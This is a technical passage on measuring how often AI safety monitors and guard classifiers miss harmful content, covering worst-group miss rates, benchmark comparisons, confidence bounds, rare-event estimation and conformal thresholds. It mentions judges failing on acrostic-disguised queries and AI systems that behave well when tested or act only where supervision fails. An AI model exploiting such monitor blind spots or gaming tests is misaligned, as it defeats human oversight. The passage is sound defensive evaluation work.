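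Li and colleagues suggest using a known group as a guide for choosing α. In a data set on the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5 percent of the patients, so they set α = 0.05, which also covers every other group of that size.

### Estimating the worst case and the certificate α*

With ten categories and plenty of items in each, an evaluator can calculate W_α directly from ten miss rates. With continuous features or many combinations, hardly any two items share the same Z. The test then shows whether the monitor missed each item but not μ(Z), the miss rate for items like it. Li and colleagues estimate it in these steps:

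1. Divide the test items into several parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a regression model μ̂ that predicts the loss from Z. Any machine learning method will do.
3. Find the level that μ̂ exceeds for a share α of the items. Items above this level form the estimated worst subpopulation.
4. On the fold set aside, calculate CVaR_α of the predictions μ̂(Z).
5. Add a correction, which is 1/α times the sum of (observed loss − predicted loss) over the items in the estimated worst subpopulation, divided by the number of items in the fold.
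6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the regression predicts an average miss rate of 26 percent in the worst fifth, but the monitor misses only 21 percent of the held-out items there. The correction is −5 points, which brings the estimate to 21 percent. When the estimated worst subpopulation contains exactly a share α of the fold, the predictions cancel and the estimate equals the observed average loss of the items in it, so the regression affects the estimate only by determining which items are included.

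A regression that picks the wrong items tends to understate the danger, because no subpopulation of the required size has a higher expected loss than the true worst one. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average of n items, provided the regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The proof assumes that the values of μ(Z) vary smoothly around the edge of the tail. This assumption fails when there are only a handful of categories, but the direct calculation is available in that case.

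An evaluator who finds it hard to choose α can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which W_α stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this value the certificate of robustness, α*. If the ten-category monitor may miss at most 10 percent, α* is about 0.54, which means that every subpopulation with at least 54 percent of the harmful items meets the limit and some smaller ones do not. For a monitor that misses 6 percent in every category, subpopulations of any size meet the limit, so α* is 0. A smaller α* is better, and a value above 0.5 means that a subpopulation with more than half of the harmful items can exceed the limit.

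Li and colleagues tried the method on one simulated and two real problems, none of which involved a safety monitor. In the simulation, the correct classification rule reversed for 5 percent of cases. The true worst average loss at α = 0.3 was 0.647, and the estimates approached it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000. On records of 4,788 warfarin patients, linear regression did as well as three other methods even in the worst 5 percent, where all four had losses of up to six times the average.

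The third test was to choose between four models that classify land use in satellite images. Li and colleagues estimated W_α on older images, using features such as location and year, and then checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Loss, older images | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
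| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest W_α and performed best on the later images. This result is encouraging, but it is one choice among four models, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because it already had a reputation for coping well with new data.

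### How much monitors vary

Published tests of monitors show large differences between groups. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 monitors on over 100,000 items from eight domains. They collected more than 150 real safety policies, had language models with weak safety training write items that break a specific rule in those policies, and paired these with harmless items on the same topic. The table gives equal weight to each of the twelve domains and subdomains they report, so the last column is W_α at α = 0.25.

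| Monitor | Average miss rate | Worst domain | Average of the three worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 18.0% | 45.4% (code) | 30.6% |
| WildGuard | 24.5% | 49.7% (code) | 40.2% |
| LLM Guard | 33.3% | 66.9% (code) | 53.2% |
| Aegis Defensive | 33.8% | 63.8% (law) | 50.9% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 46.5% | 68.6% (education) | 65.4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 52.5% | 56.1% (education) | 56.0% |

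LLM Guard is slightly better than Aegis Defensive on average but slightly worse on both tail metrics. Those metrics can mislead when used alone. LlamaGuard 3 (1B), in the last row, has a lower worst-domain miss rate than the three monitors above it, but its F1 scores imply that it raises alarms on harmless items about as often as on harmful ones. A monitor that flags items almost at random misses about the same share of harmful items in every domain. A comparison of worst groups therefore needs a fixed false alarm rate, like any other comparison of miss rates. Kang and colleagues had to compare the monitors' ordinary verdicts instead, because several commercial monitors do not provide a score.

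Some of the variation in detection rates probably reflects what each developer set out to catch. LlamaGuard 4 detected 75.9 percent of harmful cybersecurity items but only 3.4 percent of items that break European data protection rules, which may fall outside its policy. Even if that explains the gap, an operator who relies on the monitor to catch such items would still miss most of them.

Kang and colleagues also found that an update can improve the average while one category gets worse. On rules for Instagram, the average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version of LlamaGuard to 0.605 for the fourth, and the score on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the score on hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions.

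Differences between monitors can be even larger within a single category. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic-language test, includes 60 unsafe responses about suicide and self-harm. Qwen3Guard detected 91.7 percent of them, Llama Guard 4 detected 23.3 percent, and a classifier called PolyGuard (not the benchmark of Kang and colleagues) detected 5.0 percent. Even with only 60 items, sampling error could not plausibly explain such gaps. Accuracy can hide a low detection rate within a category, just as it does overall. On sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4 detected only 12.1 percent of unsafe responses but had an accuracy of 73.3 percent because most of the items were safe.

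Error rates can also vary by language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a moderation classifier missed 19 to 54 percent of implicit hate speech across eleven languages and flagged 39 to 62 percent of harmless comparison items. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' scores in English and in African languages, and the models that did better in English often had a larger gap between the two.

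### When the named categories hide the weakness

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested four language models and seven automated safety judges in Chinese. On disguised queries, the models' rate of unsafe answers ranged from 18 to 24 percent across harm categories. For the judges, they report how often a verdict conflicts with the reference label, which counts misses and false alarms together. Six of the seven judges had conflict rates between 14.2 and 23.6 percent in every harm category on these queries, so no category stands out. The seventh, the PolyGuard classifier, had rates from 59.1 to 80.3 percent.

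When Yang and colleagues grouped the same responses by the method of disguise, they found a much worse weakness than grouping by harm category had revealed. Two of the 21 methods use acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines. No judge detected more than 26.4 percent of the unsafe responses to queries disguised by one of these methods, or more than 13.8 percent for the other. Together, the two methods account for 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe responses to disguised queries (24 percent), and every judge missed at least about 79 percent of those 1,722.

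That 24 percent is a share of the test set, and real users probably send far fewer acrostics. Likewise, α is a fraction of the test set rather than of real traffic. If attackers discover a subpopulation with 1 percent of the test items, it may make up half the harmful traffic that week, and W_α at α = 0.2 does not cover a change that large.

As *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter, and a data set's labels may not describe them. Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some margin ε, while keeping the group as coherent as possible. Without the coherence requirement, the search could return the set of all missed items, which has a miss rate of 100 percent but gives the developer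 no new information.

Checking whether a group is real usually takes human labour. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced this labour by having an algorithm choose which of a toxicity classifier's errors an annotator should look at. On several groups, they reached competitive accuracy with only 2 to 10 percent of the available group-membership labels. But people had already defined the groups in this test, so it shows that the method can recover known groups with few labels. Whether it can find groups that nobody has thought of is harder to test, because there is no list to compare the results with.

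### The worst of many noisy figures

The highest miss rate observed across groups overestimates the highest true miss rate on average, and this bias grows as groups become smaller or more numerous. Suppose a monitor has a true miss rate of 6 percent in each of ten categories, and the test has 50 harmful items per category. Some categories will have more misses than others by chance, so the highest observed miss rate will be about 12 percent on average. With 500 items per category, it would still be just under 8 percent.

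Measures of the spread between groups are also biased upward. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) lists the mean deviation, the largest deviation and the variance as examples, and warns that different ways of grouping the same data can produce different amounts of bias. A simple correction for the variance is to subtract the average squared standard error of the group figures and report zero if the result is negative.

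In the example with miss rates from 1 to 30 percent, the variance across categories is 73.8 squared percentage points. With 100 items per category, sampling error accounts for about 4.9 of that. Subtracting this lowers the standard deviation from 8.6 to 8.3 points, so nearly all of the spread is real. For the monitor with the same true miss rate everywhere, the correction would remove nearly all of the variance across categories on average.

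*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) argues that dropping small groups from the comparison can exclude the people who are already worst served. For monitors, doing so could remove the rare languages and rare types of attack that an evaluator should worry about. It seems better to find the worst group on one half of the items and measure its miss rate on the other half. In the example with equal true rates, this gives 6 percent on average, whichever category looks worst on the first half. The method of Li and colleagues has the same safeguard, since it selects the worst subpopulation and measures it on separate data.

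### When the worst case for accuracy is not the worst case for harm

So far we have defined the worst subpopulation as the one where the monitor makes the most errors. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, argue that this can be the wrong target when someone uses the predictions to allocate a limited resource. They describe an emergency room with two types of patient. The first type has outcomes that are very hard to predict but almost never needs intensive treatment. The second type has more predictable outcomes, but these patients' needs differ widely. A search for the lowest accuracy selects a day full of the first type, when any decision would be fine, rather than a day full of the second type, when allocation is hard.

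Ren and colleagues measured the difference on US census data. In one task, a model predicted which people had low incomes, and an agency in each state had a fixed number of places in a support programme. They searched for the most harmful shift of limited size, both between states and among the people within a state. The shift that most increased the model's error rate caused, on average, only 14 percent as much allocation loss as the shift that most increased allocation loss. A stress test based on accuracy would therefore have greatly understated the programme's possible allocation loss.

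A team that reviews a fixed number of alarms has the same kind of problem. Suppose it can check 100 items a day, and 60 harmless look-alikes score higher than all 40 harmful items. The team still sees every harmful item. If the number of look-alikes rises to 90, only ten harmful items fit into the queue, and the detection rate falls from 100 to 25 percent. The harmful items' scores have not changed, so the miss rate at any fixed threshold is the same as before. A search over subpopulations of harmful items could not reveal this drop, because only the harmless items changed. An operator with a review quota should therefore calculate the worst case for the whole queue.

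### Improving the worst group

Once an evaluator has found a weak group, the next step is to train the monitor to do better on it, but early results from medicine suggested that this is difficult. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records, including one dataset of 212,140 patients. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and several kinds of distributionally robust training, which gives more weight to the groups with the worst results.

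None of these approaches consistently improved results for the worst group, for individual groups or overall. In predicting hospital deaths, robust training improved calibration only slightly for patients aged 75 to 90, and with patients grouped by age it made predictions worse for some younger groups. The models were small by current standards and each group was defined by a single attribute, so robust training could affect a modern monitor differently.

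Pfohl and colleagues also had difficulty identifying the worst group. Average loss was mostly higher in groups where more patients died, but the order of the groups changed when they measured how well the model ranked patients within each group. Similarly, a category with a 30 percent miss rate may contain more ambiguous items than the others, so perhaps no monitor would do much better on it. Comparing several monitors on the same category helps show whether the problem is specific to one of them. If the weakness is real, Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data from the group, or more informative data about it, over changing the training objective.

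## Estimating tail figures from a limited test set

Even a large test set contains few of the items that determine a tail figure. Suppose a monitor catches all n harmful items in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor catches all n harmful items in a test set, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same bound for side effects in small medical trials. A monitor that catches all 300 harmful items in a test set could still have a miss rate of almost 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent requires the monitor to catch about 3,000 harmful items without a miss.

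Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a perfect score should change anyone's mind. Her example is AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor's misses. If the monitor's miss rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 percent, finding no misses in 520 items is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so a perfect score is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate.

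Better attacks can replace some of the missing data. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team succeeds in 90 percent of its campaigns against a weak system and 10 percent against a strong one. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely against the strong system. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence for distinguishing a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. But nobody knows the red team's success rates beforehand, so an evaluator would have to estimate them by testing the same red team against monitors of known quality.

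### When there are a few errors

When a test produces one or more errors, the usual choice is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower end is the error rate that would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least the observed number of errors, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at most that number. All three tests in the table have an observed false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

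| Harmless items | False alarms | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.12% |

In the million-item service, the first interval corresponds to between about 25 and 5,600 false alarms a day. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17 percent for its coding agent monitor, based on 52 dangerous actions, which gives an interval of about 8 to 30 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of an interval is often zero when the true rate is small, so the interval can't show whether a failure is rare or impossible.

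These calculations assume independent items, and test sets for monitors often violate that assumption. Suppose 3,000 harmful prompts consist of 120 attacks, each in 25 versions. If the monitor catches either all versions of an attack or none, the test has only 120 independent results, and the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score is 2.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Most real test sets fall in between, so it helps to publish the number of distinct attacks along with the number of prompts.

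### When the threshold comes from the same data

An evaluator who wants a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and has 1,000 harmless items would set the threshold τ at the second-highest score, so that exactly one item scores above it and triggers an alarm. The false alarm rate on new items will tend to be higher. For independent items with distinct scores, the true share of harmless items that score above the j-th highest of n test scores averages j/(n + 1). With j = 2 and n = 1,000, this average is 2/1,001, or about 0.2 percent, twice the target. In 95 percent of such tests, the true false alarm rate lies between 0.024 and 0.56 percent.

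The detection rate inherits this error, because it depends on where τ happened to fall. Let d be the detection rate at false alarm rate f, m the number of harmful items, and g the slope of the ROC curve at f. For large samples,

variance of the measured detection rate ≈ d(1 − d)/m + g²·f(1 − f)/n.

The first term is the ordinary sampling error for harmful items, and the second comes from uncertainty in the threshold. Suppose the detection rate is 70 percent at f = 0.1 percent and rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in f. With 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless items, the harmful items contribute a standard error of 2.0 points and the threshold contributes 2.7. The combined standard error is 3.4 points, but an evaluator who treated the threshold as fixed would report only 2.0.

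The bootstrap estimates both errors together, without a formula for the slope:

1. Draw n harmless items at random, with replacement, from the n in the test set, and m harmful items from the m harmful ones.
2. Choose τ again on the new harmless items, by the original rule.
3. Calculate the detection rate of the new harmful items at this τ.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

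The second step is easy to leave out, but without it the interval covers only the first term of the formula. If the test set contains several versions of each attack, the evaluator should draw whole attacks instead of single prompts.

The bootstrap fails where data are scarcest. If the monitor missed nothing, every resample also contains no misses, so the interval runs from zero to zero, while the exact upper bound is about 3/m. Resampled thresholds can't exceed the highest score in the test set, and when only one or two items score above τ, they take only a few values. With so few items, it seems safer to choose τ on one half of the data and calculate exact intervals for both error rates on the other half. The intervals are then valid for the chosen τ, but wider because each uses only half the items.

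### A simple bound for CVaR and why it fails

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, needs a different bound because the losses can take many values. Let every loss lie between 0 and 1. Write F(x) for the true share of losses no larger than x, and F̂(x) for the share in a sample of n. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

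F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − ε for every x at once, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This turns into a bound on CVaR through Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)₊]/α. The expected excess over t is the area between F and 1 to the right of t, so for any t between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α ≤ t + (1/α) ∫ₜ¹ (1 − F(x)) dx ≤ t + (1/α) ∫ₜ¹ (1 − F̂(x)) dx + ε(1 − t)/α.

Now choose the t that minimizes the expression for the sample. The first two terms on the right become the sample's own CVaR, and the last is at most ε/α. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

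CVaR_α ≤ sample CVaR_α + ε/α.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.039. At α = 0.05 the margin is 0.77 on a scale that ends at 1, so the bound is useless. Cutting the margin to 0.05 would take about 240,000 harmful items.

The bound is so loose because the inequality allows the same error at every point of the distribution. Lowering F̂ by 0.039 everywhere is equivalent to assuming that 3.9 percent of all harmful items have the maximum loss and never appeared in the sample. These items would make up more than three quarters of the worst 5 percent. But if they existed, the chance of seeing none of them in 1,000 draws would be less than one in 10¹⁶.

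The bound is loose for a monitor that catches all 1,000 items. The exact binomial bound limits that monitor's miss rate to 0.3 percent, so CVaR at α = 0.05 could be no higher than 0.003 ÷ 0.05 = 0.06, even if every miss had the maximum loss.

### One bound for every quantile-based measure

Snell and colleagues build a bound that is tighter in the tail and also covers every other measure based on quantiles. They first find a function G that, with 95 percent confidence, is nowhere above F. A distribution function that is too low puts too much weight on high losses, so each quantile of G is at least as large as the true one. Any average of G's quantiles with non-negative weights is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Bounds on the mean, the quantile and CVaR all come from the same G, and the 95 percent confidence covers them together, so an auditor can choose the measure after seeing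 the results.

To construct G, a lower confidence bound on the cumulative distribution function F of the loss, one sorts the observed losses and bounds F at each one. For continuous losses, F at the i-th smallest loss behaves like the i-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Its distribution is known exactly and varies much less near the ends than in the middle. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, like the DKW inequality, allows the same margin everywhere. The Berk–Jones statistic converts each deviation into a probability, which gives narrower margins at the ends. Beyond the highest observed loss, G assigns all the remaining weight to the maximum possible loss.

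The new part of the method is a truncated Berk–Jones statistic. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the bounds on the lowest losses are irrelevant, but they still use up part of the permitted 5 percent chance of error. Snell and colleagues drop those bounds and allocate the whole 5 percent to the tail.

They tested the bounds on a model that lists the objects in photographs. In each of 1,000 random trials, they used 500 images to choose among 500 thresholds and 1,500 others to measure the actual loss. The bound had to hold for all the thresholds at once, so they divided the 5 percent by 500. The table shows average results for CVaR at α = 0.1.

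| Method | Guaranteed CVaR | Actual CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| DKW at 50 separate quantiles | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Order statistics at 50 separate quantiles | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is as loose as the simple formula predicts. With 500 images and an error chance of 0.05/500, ε is about 0.096, so the bound treats almost all of the worst tenth as maximum losses. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for the shape of the tail, and truncation adds a smaller gain. Even the best guarantee is twice the actual value. None of the CVaR guarantees failed in the 1,000 trials, although the method permits failures in 5 percent of them, so there may be room for tighter bounds.

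Covering every measure loosens the bound on each. Berk–Jones bounded the mean at 0.088, while a method designed only for the mean bounded it at 0.055. The guarantees also depend on which measure the developer uses to choose the threshold. On a task of labelling emotions in online comments, choosing by CVaR instead of the mean lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.700 to 0.570 but raised the guaranteed mean from 0.147 to 0.241.

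None of these tasks involved a safety monitor. For a monitor's misses, n is the number of harmful items in the test set, and 500 is already fairly large. The bound also requires losses to have a fixed maximum, because it always puts some weight on that maximum. On a severity scale of 1, 10 and 100, it puts weight on 100 even if the test contained no catastrophic miss.

### Wrong labels in the tail

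Confidence intervals say nothing about wrong labels, and a few of those can ruin a measurement at a strict false alarm rate. Let η be the share of supposedly harmless items that are actually harmful. If they resemble other harmful items, the monitor detects them at its usual rate d, and

apparent false alarm rate = (1 − η)·f + η·d.

Suppose a monitor flags 0.1 percent of harmless items and 80 percent of harmful ones, and 50 of 10,000 items labelled harmless are actually harmful. The apparent false alarm rate is then about 0.5 percent, and about four fifths of the apparent false alarms are correct.

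The result is worse if the evaluator uses these labels to set the threshold. A limit of 0.1 percent permits ten alarms, and if the 40 detectable mislabelled items score above all the truly harmless ones, they account for all ten. Only ten of the 50 mislabelled items then score above the threshold, so the detection rate there is about 20 percent instead of 80 percent. The labelling errors lower the detection rate more for monitors that are better at finding harmful items the annotators overlooked.

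A harmless item mislabelled as harmful usually scores low, so it looks like a miss. If the true miss rate is 1 percent and 1 percent of the harmful labels are wrong, about half the apparent misses are label errors.

Only the highest-scoring items labeled harmless affect the threshold, so people can check them by hand. They can work down from the highest score until they have confirmed one more harmless item than the number of false alarms allowed, then set τ at the score of that last item. In the example, this takes about 51 items. At least two reviewers should label each item without seeing its score or original label. It also helps to mix in items from elsewhere so that reviewers can't guess why an item was selected.

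Checking only the apparent errors favors the monitor, because corrections can remove errors but never add them. The 50 mislabelled items include ten that the monitor missed, which stay undiscovered among the low scores. If the evaluator moved the 40 discovered items into a harmful set of 500, the detection rate would rise from 80 to 81.5 percent only because the ten missed items were left out. Removing the 40 items from the test avoids this. To compare two monitors, the evaluator should check the highest-scoring items of both, because checking only one monitor's items would make that monitor look better.

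### Events too rare to sample

A language model may give a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts, and a test with one answer per request will almost never show it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

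Importance sampling can estimate a small probability of harm from fewer answers. It draws answers x from a second model q that misbehaves more often than the target model p, and gives each answer the weight p(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. The estimate is the average of the weight times h(x), where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under p and 1 in 2 under q. Of 1,000 answers drawn from q, about 500 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is then 500 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the probability under p.

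The weights vary wildly if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues make q by adding to the target's activations a vector that weakens its tendency to refuse. They bring q closer to the target by mixing the two models' predictions and switching back to the target after the first few words. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harm, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹². If q hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the target does produce, importance sampling will usually give an estimate that is too low but looks precise.

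Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer harmfully. For one request, a harmless-looking rewrite raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would do so from about one in a million to 19 percent. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk over many queries. If a share s of queries have a harm probability of at most c, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds c is 1 − sⁿ. Estimates from 30 percent of their rewritten requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. Since both parts contained rewrites of the same 309 requests, this was an easier test than deployment would be.

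Their method requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only the model's responses. They turn random vectors into prompts and measure how severe each response is. They keep the prompts that produced the worst tenth of responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. The probability of a rare event is then a product of larger probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). The longest tenth of responses began at 878 tokens, the longest tenth of those at 1,719, and the next at 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03 percent, from 3,700 queries.

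Eshra and colleagues studied overlong and repetitive responses, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the sense that matters here. Their prompts are strings assembled from a second model's vocabulary and do not resemble real traffic. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore describe their results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often such responses occur in use.

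### From misbehavior to misses

Both methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, which is not the monitor's miss rate. The quantity an operator cares about combines the two:

Pr(harmful and missed) = Pr(harmful) × Pr(missed | harmful).

Multiplying an estimate of the first factor by the miss rate from an ordinary test set gives a reliable figure only if the monitor does as well on the rare harmful answers as on the test items. The Alignment Project, the research fund behind the agenda on learning theory discussed earlier, notes that an AI system trying to evade supervision may act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. The miss rate on those cases could be close to 100 percent.

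A better approach is to run the monitor on the importance samples themselves. Let wᵢ be the weight of answer i, hᵢ = 1 if it is harmful, and mᵢ = 1 if it raises no alarm. For a given request,

miss rate ≈ Σ wᵢhᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢhᵢ.

None of the work above has done this, and it would require several things that are not yet in place. The second model makes harmful answers common, but not harmful answers that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 1 percent of harmful answers, 500 of them contain about five misses, whose weights may be very unequal. The second model would have to produce harmful answers that escape the monitor. The judge that decides what is harmful must also be better than the monitor, because harm that both miss is counted as harmless.

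Probes read activations, and the altered model's activations differ from the target model's, so the evaluator would have to feed each answer back through the target model before scoring it. To get a miss rate for the whole service, the evaluator also needs a realistic mix of requests, with each request weighted by how often it leads to harm. A monitor that scores only the prompt gives the same verdict whatever the model answers, so the evaluator has to search over prompts instead.

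### Estimating without finding a failure

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling, which still has to produce examples of the failure, with activation extrapolation, which does not. Both were used to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular output on random inputs, when that output is too rare to sample. The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that cause the output. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and used it to estimate the probability of the extreme values that would cause the output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

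Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating risk from a model's internal structure, which may reveal risks that no test has triggered. A red team can search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever an input looks like a test, so finding no failures is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an input that activates all 20. A rough estimate might be enough to tell a deceptive model from an honest one, because a deceptive model that occasionally misjudges whether it is being tested should have a far higher probability of catastrophe.

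The argument also applies to monitors in principle, because a model and its monitor together form one larger network whose output can be "harmful but no alarm". Applying it still requires a formal definition of harm, which the Alignment Research Center calls a catastrophe detector and does not yet know how to build reliably.

Multiplying the features' probabilities assumes that the features are independent. If 20 features each activate 1 percent of the time, the product is 10⁻⁴⁰, but if one hidden cause activates all of them, the true probability is 1 percent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in an existing method, which splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Uncorrelated parts are guaranteed to be independent only under stronger assumptions, such as a joint normal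 distribution, so the estimate can be biased when activations are not normally distributed.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example where modelling a network one layer at a time produces a wrong estimate. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement.

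Accurately estimating tail probabilities for arbitrary networks is at least NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by using the information that training put into the network, but its methods had not beaten importance sampling when it published the argument. An estimate also holds only for the input distribution the evaluator specifies, and a model that recognizes a particular future input could fail on that input alone.

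## Setting the alarm threshold with a guarantee

An operator can fix the highest acceptable miss rate first and then use labelled items to find a threshold that meets it, instead of choosing a threshold and then estimating its error rates, as described so far. These items, called the calibration set, must be separate from the data used to train the monitor. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, provides a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Its guarantee holds for any monitor, even a very poor one.

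### The basic rule

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 harmful items. The operator scores them and sets the monitor to raise an alarm on every new item that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. The chance of missing a new harmful item is then at most 5 percent.

The proof uses only symmetry. If nothing sets the new harmful item apart from the 99 harmful calibration items, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The monitor misses the item only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score, which puts it among the five lowest of the 100. The chance of that is 5/100, and ties can only reduce it.

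The calibration items and the new item are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, so that nothing sets the new item apart. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but dependent items can be too.

For a miss limit ε and n harmful calibration items, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. (Most papers on this subject write α for the limit, but here α is still the tail fraction.) If k is zero, the operator would have to raise an alarm on everything. The smallest usable calibration set therefore has 19 harmful items for a limit of 5 percent and 999 for a limit of 0.1 percent.

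In an early example from robotics, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tuned one system to warn drivers when another car would come too close, and another to warn when a robot would fail to pick up an object. It used a slightly more cautious version of the rule and recommends about 30 unsafe examples for a 5 percent limit on the miss rate. On one set of driving data, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. The grasping system's false alarm rate was 11 percent with a 5 percent miss limit and 4 percent with a 10 percent limit.

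The rule uses only harmful items, so its guarantee does not depend on the base rate and does not limit false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping system's scores with random noise, the system still kept the miss rate within the guarantee by raising an alarm on 90 to 95 percent of the safe attempts.

Too little calibration data can also force a high false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from n harmful items, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 99 harmful items and a miss rate limit of 0.1 percent, the false alarm rate is at least 90 percent, however good the monitor is.

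### An average guarantee and one for the set at hand

The 5 percent miss rate in the basic rule is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 harmful items, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold lies between about 1.7 and 10 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets, and it exceeds 5 percent for about 44 percent of them.

This spread also appears in experiments. Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014 in their miss rates at a limit of 6 percent, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, although they describe the variance as very low. Some of this spread comes from the small number of unsafe examples in each test.

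Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to graded losses. Let the loss of a harmful item be zero if the monitor catches it and its severity, up to a maximum B, if the monitor misses it. The procedure has three steps:

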